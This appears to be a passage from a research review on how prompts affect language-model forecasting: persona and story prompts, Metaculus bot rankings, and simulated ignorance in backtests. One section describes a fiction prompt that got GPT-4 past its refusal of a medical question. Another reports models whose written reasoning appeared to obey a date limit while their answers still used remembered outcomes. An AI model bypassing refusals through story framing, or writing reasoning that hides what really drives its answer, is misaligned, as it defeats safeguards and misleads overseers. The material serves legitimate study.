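The method finds the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. The prompt about 100 similar cases was third in the list. Its test statistic of −2.56 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.010, which would be significant in a study of one prompt. But the limit for third place out of 37 is 0.004, and no later result met its limit either, so this result did not count as significant.

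The researchers also planned a simpler analysis that treated all the forecasts as independent. Before correction, nine prompts looked better than the control and two looked worse. After correction, the same two were still worse, but only three were still better: the two about similar cases in the table and one that asked the model to state a general principle first. Four models answering the same question are likely to be wrong together, so the forecasts are not independent. The main analysis is the better guide because it allowed for differences between questions and models.

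A non-significant result does not prove that a prompt has no effect. The estimates have a standard error of about 0.0055, so the true effect of the superforecaster persona could plausibly lie anywhere between an improvement of 0.012 and a worsening of 0.010. For comparison, the best and worst of the four models differed by 0.019. The study rules out large gains from a persona, but not small ones that might be worth having when they take no extra effort. It also compared every prompt with the same control forecasts, so if those happened to be unusually inaccurate, every other prompt would have looked better than it was.

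### Why two prompts made forecasts worse

The Bayesian prompt instructed models to start with a prior probability and update it with specific information. The prompt about how often similar events have happened gave almost the same instruction in plainer words, but the two prompts had opposite estimated effects. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated Bayesian reasoning without doing it properly.

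Overconfidence is probably part of the problem. Forecasts were on average 13 percentage points from 50% with the control prompt and 20 points with the Bayesian one. The Brier score penalizes more extreme forecasts unless they are justified. But confidence cannot be the whole explanation. The prompts to propose several answers and to reason step by step both led to forecasts about 17 points from 50%, but the first increased the Brier score by 0.033, while the second reduced it by 0.011, which was not significant.

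### Longer prompts and reasoning models

Real forecasting systems use longer prompts, so a second study tested 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions. Some combined the most promising prompts from the first study. Others came from published research or OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools. The researchers also added o1 and o1-mini, two models trained to reason before answering.

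None of the 18 prompts significantly improved the forecasts. The largest estimated gain was 0.009, from a prompt that combined all the promising ideas from research on human forecasters. This is discouraging because the researchers had chosen those ideas partly for how well they worked on the same questions, which should have inflated the gain. A longer superforecaster persona improved the score by 0.002. Prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt generators improved it by 0.003 and 0.004, but one from an Anthropic tool that rewrites existing prompts worsened it by 0.006. All four of these changes could be due to chance.

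One prompt, written by experienced human forecasters, made forecasts significantly worse, by 0.023, though in the simpler analysis this effect was not significant after correction. The prompt asked the model to estimate odds, imagine related statements that might be true and revise the odds for each. Advice that helps people does not necessarily help a model, and a prompt with many steps gives the model more chances to go wrong.

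All of these models date from 2024. Newer models often reason step by step without being told to, so prompts may help them even less, but the study did not test this. The models also had no access to news articles or search tools. Telling a model what to search for could matter more than telling it how to think.

### Where AI forecasting stands

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where 0 means the teams did equally well.

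| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, which means a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. The p-value also implies a standard error of roughly 3 points, so either team could be better by up to about 6 points. Human professionals took the top four places in a ranking of people and bots, and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Most bots were much weaker than the best ones, and a team made up of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

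The 38-prompt study took its questions from ForecastBench. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between leading models and elite human forecasters was closing. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) questions what parity means when the questions come from prediction markets. For those questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Of the 527 forecasters on the site in August, 442 scored worse than the price they received. None, including the superforecasters, clearly beat it after a correction for testing 527 at once. Parity on those questions may therefore show only that both models and people have learned to stay close to the market price.

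Better prompts are unlikely to explain most of the improvement since 2024. The largest gain from any prompt in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues was 0.014 on the Brier score, which was not significant, while the models have changed a great deal. However, the Brier score and Metaculus's scale are too different to compare directly, and bot-makers do more than write prompts. After surveying 39 of them in fall 2025, Metaculus concluded that once everyone uses a leading model, scaffolding makes a much larger difference. Scaffolding is the software around the model, which may search for news, run several forecasts and combine them. After an earlier survey, Metaculus recommended combining forecasts and reading a bot's past reasoning to improve both its prompts and its scaffolding. These surveys cannot isolate the effect of the prompt, because skilled developers may make several good choices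 at once.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* project also has a separate leaderboard that runs every major model with one fixed prompt, so any improvement there comes from the models and not from better prompts. To measure what prompts have added, researchers could run the best prompts of 2024 and 2026 on models from both years. The questions would have to be about events after every model's knowledge cutoff, and every model would need the same recent news articles so that the older models were not at a disadvantage.

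## Forecasts written as stories set in the future

Schoenegger and colleagues tested 38 forecasting prompts, all of which requested a probability directly. With a story prompt, the model is instead told to write a scene, usually set after the event, in which a character states the outcome. In 2023, story prompts led GPT-4 to name Oscar winners far more often than direct questions did, partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer the direct questions. A later study tested 12 newer models on hundreds of events, and most of the models forecast worse in a script than in a direct answer.

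### A newspaper from 2031

A user could give a model with training data up to 2026 the top of a newspaper page dated 3 March 2031. If the model treated the page as genuine, it would have to predict what the world might be like by then, and each continuation would be one sample from its forecast. The user could run the prompt 1,000 times and count the continuations that report a particular event. However, the training data contains no genuine newspapers from 2031. Any page in it with that date came from a novel, a parody or a printing error, so even a perfect predictor might continue the prompt as fiction.

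*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem using the example of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, as it might look in 2050. The paper compares training data collection to a camera. A model learns to predict what the camera will show, and a prompt is evidence only that a certain text appeared in front of it. The date on the text could be false, so the model has to infer who wrote the text, when and why, and it may conclude that someone in the present is pretending to write from the future. Replying to a reader of the online version, one of the researchers called this kind of inference a "conceptual handle" and did not expect a network to carry it out literally.

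An invented example shows how much the source matters. As in the mixture formula, the model averages over the sources that could have produced the page:

| | Genuine page from 2031 | Fiction written before 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the source, given the title and date | 5% | 95% |
| Probability that the main story is a catastrophe | 4% | 40% |

The model would write about a catastrophe with a probability of 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 40%, or about 38%, although its forecast for the real front page is 4%. If the prompt also includes a long table of share prices, and such tables are 50 times as common in genuine pages as in fictional ones, the probability that the page is genuine rises from 5% to 72%. The probability of a catastrophe then falls to 14%, which is still more than three times the forecast.

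Hubinger and colleagues tested whether a GPT-3.5 model treats text about the future as fiction by asking it whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its judgements were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers concluded only tentatively that the model treats such text as fiction. They had planned to include an example in which a future date seemed to improve a model's writing, but removed it after further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

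A more convincing label can change what a model writes without making the text more reliable. Another GPT-3.5 model, given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", wrote that no single solution exists. When Hubinger and colleagues presented the title as a technical report from ARC, a research organization, the model wrote a text announcing a full solution. They point out that the second text may be the model's best attempt at a solution or only its idea of what such a report would claim. The same doubt would apply to a confident front page from 2031 written by a model.

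They suggest two changes to training that might help. Developers could train the model on documents in date order, so that it always predicts newer text from older text. They could also label every document with its true date and web address, then prompt the model with a future date. The labels in CTRL worked somewhat like this, but the years in its news examples fell within the period its training data covered. The model would also rely less on a future label if it had seen false labels in training.

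Even if the model treats the page as genuine, it may also treat an AI as the likely author. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to seeing the record of an exceptionally strong chess game. If the game was played in 1990, the players were probably human, but if it was played in 2022, at least one was almost certainly a computer. Their main concern is safety, because a model that predicts a future AI's writing might reproduce an attempt to manipulate the reader. In an ordinary forecast, the page may reflect the imagined AI's habits and mistakes as well as the likely news.

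### A family watching the Oscars

A prompt that openly requests a scene presents the text as fiction, so the question of whether it is authentic doesn't arise. Pham and Cunningham (2024) tested such prompts in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, using versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a stated knowledge cutoff of September 2021. In April and early May 2023, two research assistants asked both models about the Academy Awards of March 2022. Each assistant ran every prompt 50 times on each model, giving 100 trials per prompt on each model.

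The direct prompt listed an award's nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt listed the same nominees and asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model named the actual winner.

| Award and winner | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
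|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor, Will Smith | 17 | 80 | 19 | 97 |
| Best Supporting Actor, Troy Kotsur | 1 | 2 | 25 | 100 |
| Best Supporting Actress, Ariana DeBose | 34 | 73 | 35 | 99 |
| Best Actress, Jessica Chastain | 0 | 0 | 13 | 42 |
| Best Picture, *CODA* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

For every award, GPT-4 named the winner more often in stories, but most of its stories still got Best Picture wrong. Pham and Cunningham suggest that this award was harder to predict because it had ten nominees instead of five.

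GPT-3.5's stories could be consistent but wrong. J. K. Simmons won Best Supporting Actor in 83% of its scenes and Olivia Colman won Best Actress in 69%, but neither won the real award. Anyone who read those percentages as probabilities would have been far too confident. The two prompts also call for different kinds of answer, since a good reply to "who is most likely to win?" always names the favourite, while a realistic set of scenes would sometimes have an outsider win.

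### Willingness and accuracy

In the table, refusals and lists of several names count as failures. With the direct prompt, GPT-4 gave a single name for Best Actor in only 26 trials, choosing Will Smith in 19 and Denzel Washington in 7, so 73% of its single-name answers were right. In the stories, it gave a single name in 97 of 100 trials, always Smith.

If the direct prompt had produced a single name in 97 trials with the same 73% accuracy, about 71 of those answers would have been Smith. By this rough calculation, giving a single name more often accounts for 52 points of the 78-point gap between the two prompts, and higher accuracy accounts for the other 26. The calculation assumes that GPT-4 would have been equally accurate in the trials where it did not give a single name.

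GPT-3.5's willingness to commit to one name can explain the whole difference between the two prompts on this award. When asked directly, it gave several names in 55 trials, no name in 28, and only Smith, the correct answer, in the remaining 17. The story prompt could therefore increase the number of single-name answers but not their accuracy.

The Best Actress results are better evidence that stories can improve the model's choice of winner. With the direct prompt, GPT-4 named Kristen Stewart in 26 trials, Colman in 20 and Chastain, the actual winner, in 13. Chastain's share of those 59 answers was 22%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing among five nominees. In the stories, Chastain won 42% of the time and Stewart 24%.

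However, 100 trials for one award still test the prediction of only one event. GPT-4's most common choice in the stories was right for four of the five awards. Its most common single-name answer to the direct prompt was right for Best Actor and Best Supporting Actress, and apparently for Best Supporting Actor too. By this count, the story prompt produced one more correct prediction out of five than the direct prompt.

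Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had discouraged ChatGPT from making predictions, because the company's rules restricted uses such as tailored financial advice and gambling. They use a medical example to show how a story can get around such limits. GPT-4 refused to say what a headache and blood in the urine might mean, but when asked for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play, it wrote a doctor who mentioned an infection, kidney stones and cancer. The example shows that the model would answer, but it can't show whether the answer was right because there was no real patient.

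Pham and Cunningham repeated some of the Oscar trials in May 2024 with updated models. GPT-3.5, whose training data now ran to January 2022, two months before the ceremony, named Smith in every trial with either prompt. It named Chastain in 52% of trials with the direct prompt and 53% with the story prompt. Pham and Cunningham conclude that stories consistently did better, but these results show almost no difference.

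Refusals are also a smaller problem in newer models. Schoenegger and colleagues tested four of them on 38 prompts, and the models failed to give a forecast only 0.8% to 4.3% of the time. More than a third of those refusals came from one prompt that told models not to answer if they felt unable to forecast. A story prompt can do little to get more forecasts from a model that already answers more than 95% of direct questions.

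### Possible leaks past the cutoff

A model may have seen text from after its stated cutoff. To check for leaks, Pham and Cunningham asked about facts the models could not have predicted, including winning lottery numbers and the last four teams in the 2022 US college basketball tournament. Both models failed with both kinds of prompt. The research assistants also left ChatGPT's optional web search off. Subscribers got it around 12 May 2023, after the Oscar trials had ended.

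These checks would probably catch a model trained on a lot of text from 2022, but they could miss a small leak, since far more pages name the Oscar winners than any week's lottery numbers. GPT-3.5's failures do not rule out a leak in GPT-4 either, because the two models may have had different training data despite having the same stated cutoff.

The award results are mixed evidence on whether GPT-4's training data included coverage of the ceremony. GPT-4 named DeBose as the winner in 99% of its stories, although her film, *West Side Story*, did not reach cinemas until December 2021. That prediction could have come from history, since Rita Moreno had won the same award for the same role in 1962. The Best Picture results are evidence against a leak, because a model trained on coverage of the ceremony would probably have named *CODA*, and only 18% of the 2023 stories did. In May 2024, when GPT-4's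 training data ran to December 2023, every story named *CODA*.

The same 2024 model named *CODA* in only 2% of direct trials, even though the result was now in its training data. A model can therefore know a fact but fail to give it when asked directly, and a story can bring out a memorized fact as well as a forecast. This means a training-data leak could also have produced the 2023 pattern of low scores for direct questions and high scores for stories. Another check would be to search the 2023 Best Actor scenes for something a forecaster would not have predicted, such as Will Smith walking on stage and hitting the comedian Chris Rock, as he did at the real ceremony.

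### The Federal Reserve chair and the economist

Pham and Cunningham also asked for monthly US inflation and unemployment figures from September 2021 onwards. Both models refused the direct prompt every time, so this experiment can compare the accuracy of different stories but cannot show whether stories were more accurate than direct answers.

In one story, an unnamed economist gives undergraduates the figures during a lecture. In the other, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, gives them in an October 2022 speech. The economist's inflation figures were mostly wrong, and GPT-4's range of answers included actual inflation in only four months.

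Powell's figures covered a much wider range. For October 2021, just one month past the cutoff, the middle 90% of GPT-4's answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%, a range so wide that it could include the right answer without being useful. For eight of the months, actual inflation was among the outliers. On average, the figures were closer to consumers' expectations in a University of Michigan survey than to actual inflation, so GPT-4 may have been repeating common opinion from its training data.

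The unemployment forecasts were better. GPT-4's Powell gave figures within a narrow range that followed the actual decline and included the official rate every month. Unemployment was already falling before the cutoff, so extending that trend might also have produced good forecasts, but Pham and Cunningham did not include this comparison.

The speaker's identity may not explain why the Powell prompt produced better forecasts than the economist prompt. The Powell prompt also gave the date of the speech, asked for an outlook on interest rates, and had a different audience. A cleaner test would use the Powell prompt and change only the speaker to the economist.

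A third version of the prompt added that Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and that the US and Europe were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas. This was true and relevant, since an oil embargo would normally raise prices. GPT-3.5's inflation figures did jump in March, but GPT-4's were generally lower than without the added sentences. They were also less accurate, since US inflation rose to 9.1% in June 2022. GPT-4's unemployment figures became less accurate too. Pham and Cunningham could not explain this. They tried only one wording, so the change could have come from the prompt's added length or from the news itself.

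The 2024 repeat raises doubts about using inflation as a test. By then, GPT-4's training data contained the figures for 2022. In its stories, Powell gave the official unemployment rate in every trial but still did not give the correct inflation figures. Pham and Cunningham suggest that the word "inflation" was too vague, because the US publishes several measures of it.

### Scripts for hundreds of questions

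Lu compared the two approaches on far more events, with 334 Metaculus questions in the main set and another 130 held out. The 12 models received the same news summaries with both prompts and answered each question five times. The main score uses the median answer.

The direct prompt told the model to act as a superforecaster, look at how often similar events had happened, argue for both a higher and a lower estimate, and then give a range and a final probability. The story prompt asked for a film script of fewer than 150 words, set the day after the outcome was due, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss whether the event happened and say what probability their models had given it.

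The table shows the Brier scores of eight of the models, where lower is better.

| Model | Main set, direct | Main set, script | Held-out set, direct | Held-out set, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.131 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
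| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.179 |

The script made the forecasts of 11 of the 12 models worse on the main set and 10 of the 12 worse on the held-out set. The Brier score rose by an average of 0.040 on the main set and 0.030 on the held-out set. The worst of the 38 prompts, which were tested on different questions, raised the score by about as much.

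The size of the effect is less certain for any one model. The script increased o3's score by 0.063 on the main set but by 0.017 on the held-out set. If the direct and script scores are independent, each difference has a standard error of about 0.022, so chance is unlikely to explain the first difference but could easily explain the second.

Chance may also explain the Qwen exceptions. The larger Qwen model did better with the script on both sets, but the differences, 0.005 and 0.003, were negligible. The smaller one did worse by 0.011 on the main set and better by 0.035 on the held-out set. If the smaller model's training had suited it to scripts, it should have done better with the script on both sets.

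In Lu's results, economics and finance questions made up only a quarter of the main set but accounted for about 60% of the accuracy o3 lost with the script. On those 82 questions, o3 scored 0.135 with the direct prompt and 0.294 with the script, which is worse than always answering 50%. On the held-out set's 34 economics questions, o3 scored almost the same with both prompts, at 0.155 and 0.156.

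Economics questions often divide one figure into ranges, asking separately, for example, whether inflation will be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. A script with the wrong figure can lead to several wrong answers at once. The 82 questions may therefore provide much less evidence than 82 independent questions would, which could help explain why the result did not repeat.

The script also changed calibration. With the direct prompt, models were generally too confident about events they considered likely, though o3 and o3-pro were fairly well calibrated. With the script, o3 and o3-pro lost that advantage. Both Claude Sonnet models became severely underconfident, assigning about 50% probability to events that happened 80% of the time. Answering 50% instead of 80% for such events adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score.

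### Why the scripts did worse

Lu's two prompts differ in more than genre. The script prompt leaves out the direct prompt's instructions on how to reason, limits the length, sets the conversation after the event and requires that the speakers' models were right. The direct prompt includes a superforecaster role and the script has two expert characters, so expertise alone cannot explain the difference in results.

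A 150-word scene leaves a model little room to weigh evidence. But o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason privately before they write, so the limit should have affected them less. On the main set, the script increased their scores by an average of 0.054, compared with 0.043 for the six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek that do not reason this way. On the held-out set, the increases were 0.030 for the reasoning models and 0.047 for the others, so the evidence that private reasoning reduces this effect is mixed. A model may also use its private reasoning to plan the scene instead of the forecast.

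Another possible problem is that the characters already know what happened, so the model has to choose an outcome before giving a probability that fits it. Lu's rules required a probability above 50% if the event had happened and below 50% if it had not.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model knows this. A direct forecast would be 70%. In the scripts, the event happens 70% of the time, and the experts say their models gave it 95%. In the other 30%, it does not happen, and they say 5%. The expected Brier scores are:

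| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Direct forecast of 70% | 0.210 |
| One script | 0.381 |
| Median of five scripts | 0.331 |
| Mean of five scripts | 0.244 |

The model's underlying probability is correct in every row, but a single script shows only one possible outcome. Averaging several scripts recovers much of the lost information. Taking the median recovers less, because the median is still either 5% or 95%.

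If this is what happened in Lu's experiment, the mean should score noticeably better than the median. It did for some models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the main set improved from 0.242 with the median to 0.228 with the mean, and GPT-4.1's improved from 0.184 to 0.173. With the direct prompt, the same change improved their scores by only 0.004 and 0.003. For o3, however, the script's median and mean scores were almost identical. Its five scripts probably tended to contain the same mistake, which a random choice of outcome would not explain.

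The prompt may have made some forecasts overconfident by saying that the experts' models were "NEVER wrong on any topic". A forecaster who is never wrong has no reason to say 60%. Lu added this rule because the experts in some earlier scripts admitted that they had been wrong. It does not explain why the Claude Sonnet models became underconfident.

Those sighing experts are also a sign that dramatic convention affects the outcome of a story, since a failed prediction gives two forecasters something to talk about. Convention may have helped GPT-4 predict the Oscars, where a scene has to end with a winner. Kotsur is deaf, and his victory would make a moving scene, so GPT-4 may have chosen him partly for the story. Convention improves a forecast when the best ending is also the most likely outcome, but a question about an egg recall or a share price has no such ending. A simple way to check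 this is to compare how often the events happen in the scripts with how often they happened in reality.

Simulating a conversation does not by itself seem to make forecasts much less accurate. In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, a prompt to simulate a dialogue increased the Brier score by 0.009 and one to simulate a debate reduced it by 0.003, and neither change was significant. The forecasts from these prompts were also about as far from 50% as those from the plain prompt. But both prompts asked for an ordinary forecast, so the speakers did not have to know the outcome.

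The Oscar and Metaculus experiments also required different kinds of answer, a name and a probability respectively. An awards presenter has to name one person, so the scene is a natural way to get a choice from a model that avoids choosing. Film characters rarely state probabilities, so a forecaster who wants one could instead generate many scenes and count the outcomes, as in the newspaper example. With 100 scenes, the standard error would be at most 5 percentage points, but any bias towards a good ending would remain.

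Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one part of Lu's prompt at a time. One version would ask for a direct forecast in fewer than 150 words. Another would let the model reason in full and settle on a probability before writing the scene. A third would set the conversation before the event, with experts who can be wrong. If the second version scored as well as the direct prompt, the likely cause would be that the model had lost its chance to reason or had chosen an outcome too early. If only the third version did, the cause would be the experts' hindsight or infallibility, and a further version could test these separately by removing only one of them.

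## Asking a model to forget what happened

In Lu's scripts, experts looked back on events that the model was not supposed to know about. Researchers who test forecasting often want the reverse. They want a model that has read about an event to answer as though it had not happened yet. This instruction changes what the model writes and usually makes its answers less accurate, but its probabilities can still reflect knowledge of the outcome.

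### Backtesting

The fairest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened, wait, and score the answers. This can take months or years, and the model may be obsolete by then. Researchers often use backtesting instead. They limit the forecaster to information from before a past date and ask about events since then. This is easy with an ordinary statistical model, because they can fit it to data up to 2010 and test it on 2011. Backtesting is harder with a language model, because it usually learns from text covering the whole period.

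One solution is to use only events after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the newest models, which interest people most, have the latest cutoffs, so few such events exist for them. The other solution is simulated ignorance, which means telling the model to answer as if it knew nothing about events after a given date. If it worked, researchers could test models on decades of past events.

A backtest can give away answers even if the model has no memory of them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that it is 2025 and that the answer is already settled can rule out "yes". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another gave away their answers in a similar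 way.

Search engines also leak later information when they return only old pages, because the system that ranks the pages is new. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally known during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four defences: a date filter on searches, a second model that checks the results for later information, date limits on other tools, and a block on the sites that publish the answers. None of these removes what the forecasting model learned in training.

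### Nine models told to answer from 2023

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated ignorance with real ignorance by giving nine models 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. The answers to 201 questions became known before April 2024, the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model had probably seen them in training. The other 276 answers became known after the latest cutoff, January 2025. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, they expected similar Brier scores on both sets.

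The models did much better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. The instruction worsened their scores on the earlier questions, closing 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes knowledge of elections and wars harder to suppress than knowledge of a company's results.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help much once the models had the instruction. The table shows the remaining gap in Brier score between the two sets of questions.

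| Models | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Three trained to reason | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Six others | 0.064 | 0.067 |

The reasoning models had larger gaps, although their written reasoning appeared to follow the instruction slightly more often. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the reasoning for references to anything after the stated date. It found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the other models' answers. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36. Someone who checked only the written reasoning would have concluded that the instruction had worked.

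Li and colleagues think reward training teaches models to write reasoning that follows the instruction but still reaches the answer they remember. A simpler possible explanation is that these three models remember more outcomes, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024. It wrote that such ceasefires are rare and suggested 10% to 20% as a starting point. The forecast was good and the reasoning mentioned no events after January 2023, but a sensible person at that time might also have said 4%, so leakage of this kind is visible only in averages over many questions.

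### Were the later questions harder?

The gap could also arise if the later questions were harder. To check this, Li and colleagues scored the forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of 0.011. In the same comparison, the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. That gap of 0.13 is about twice the gaps in the table above, so these averages probably come from runs without the instruction. The human difference is small even compared with the gaps in the table.

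However, the human forecasters had up-to-date news, while the models were instructed to use only knowledge up to January 2023. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would be forecasting at most 15 months ahead on the earlier set and at least two years ahead on the later one. It should do worse on the later set even without leakage, and the human scores cannot rule out this effect.

Comparing two models on the same questions, with the same stated date, avoids this problem. On questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered the period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. Because the questions were the same, their difficulty cannot explain the difference of 0.068.

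Differences between the models might explain DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions. GPT-5.1 is a reasoning model, the researchers class DeepSeek-V3.2 as an ordinary one, and they come from different developers. But on questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data, GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 and DeepSeek 0.23, where lower is better. If GPT-5.1 is generally better by 0.02, DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions is about 0.09 larger than expected from their general ability. For differences between the models to explain that, DeepSeek would have to be unusually good at that quarter's topics for some other reason.

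Chance is harder to rule out, because the two scores are reported without a margin of error. If there were 50 questions, and the difference between the models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, the standard error would be 0.035. The gap of 0.068 would then be about twice the standard error, which suggests a real difference but isn't conclusive.

DeepSeek's advantage could also come from knowing about related events rather than remembering each answer. A model that knows who won the US election in November 2024 can make better guesses about events in December. Using that knowledge still breaks the instruction, and removing every article about a question's outcome would not be enough to make a backtest fair.

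Scores over time support the leakage explanation. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 after September 2024, and DeepSeek's rose by about 0.17 after January 2025. A general increase in difficulty would have affected both models at the same time. DeepSeek's cutoff is slightly uncertain, since Li and colleagues list it as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. A more convincing test would use two versions of one model that differ only in when their training data ends.

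### Facts and their consequences

A model follows the instruction more often when a question is directly about something it should not know. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models on questions where the answer that fits the stated date differs from the one that fits the model's real knowledge. When asked directly about a fact that had changed, such as who is president, the models switched to the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time. When asked about something that a later event had affected, they did so about 19.2% of the time. For example, a model with a stated cutoff of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, but to do so it has to ignore the pandemic that delayed them, which the question does not mention.

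Reasoning models did better on these indirect questions. With one version of the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 72% of the time, while the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 15% of the time. Li and colleagues found larger gaps in reasoning models, but the tests measure different things. A model can use the normal four-year Olympic schedule to give the answer a person would have given in 2018, even though it has learned about the delay. Most forecasting questions have no such rule, so the model has to make up a plausible probability.

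Better prompts can help with indirect questions. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate the cutoff and then recall a relevant fact with its date. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on these questions from 50.5% to 66.4%. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead lowered it to 25.1%, perhaps because the model brought up later events as it reasoned. The best prompt still failed on about a third of the questions, and the test measured whether the model chose the right answer for the period, not whether it could give a probability free of hindsight.

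### Memorized economic data

Economists are particularly interested in backtests because they have long records of inflation, growth and share prices, but those records are also in the training data. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for past US unemployment rates and gave it only the dates. Its average error was 0.03 percentage points for dates before its cutoff of October 2023 and 0.26 points for dates after it.

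They then told the model to use no information from after 2010 and asked it to predict the US economic growth rate for each quarter. In the table, an answer counts as correct if it fell on the same side of 2.5% as the actual rate. The result depended on where they put the instruction.

| Position of the instruction | Correct, 1990–2010 | Correct, 2011–2023 | Answers, 2011–2023 | Refusals, 2011–2023 |
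|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 50 | 1 |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 18 | 32 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 13 | 38 |

The instruction had almost no effect when it was in the system prompt. When it was in the user's message, the model refused most questions about later years and did worse on the rest. The authors report that accuracy after the real cutoff was only about 40%, though all these figures for later years except the first are based on few answers. A researcher who tried only one position could have concluded, depending on which they chose, that the model ignores such instructions or that it largely obeys them.

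Removing names and dates from the text is another way to hide the period from a model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this with companies' earnings calls, but GPT-4o still identified Apple in all 74 of its calls and gave the correct quarter and year for 93% of them.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, looked for leaks of later knowledge by changing only the date in a prompt. One version gave the date as May 2005, listed figures for interest rates, growth and inflation, and asked for the US interest rate a year later. The other changed the date to February 2030. In both, they told the model to ignore everything after May 2002 except those figures. A model that obeyed should have little reason to treat 2005 and 2030 differently, but none of the three models tested passed. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that a model might respond to 2030 for other reasons, such as the role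 of future years in science fiction. Forecasts usually differed much less between two future dates, so a general sensitivity to dates probably explains only part of the result.

In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) at the San Francisco Federal Reserve and two universities used nearly the same prompt for past dates and for live forecasts. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to estimate US inflation in the current month and compared its errors with those of the Cleveland Federal Reserve's statistical model. Inflation was less volatile in the later periods, so the ratio of the two errors is more informative than either alone.

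| Period | How the forecast was made | GPT-4 Turbo's squared error ÷ Cleveland Fed's | GPT-4 Turbo wrong about direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 – April 2023 | Backtest, before the model's cutoff | 2.2 | 24% |
| May 2023 – April 2024 | Backtest, after the cutoff | 12.8 | 67% |
| May 2024 – June 2025 | Live | 7.3 | 54% |

The backtests in the middle row used the same instruction about dates as those in the first row, but the model did about as badly on them as it did live. Its good results in the first row therefore depended on what it had seen in training.

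The leak is clear in the model's inflation forecasts. When the prompt set the date in May 2021, 17.5% of its forecasts for inflation a year later were exactly 8.6%. Inflation had not passed 5% in the previous ten years, but the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53%.

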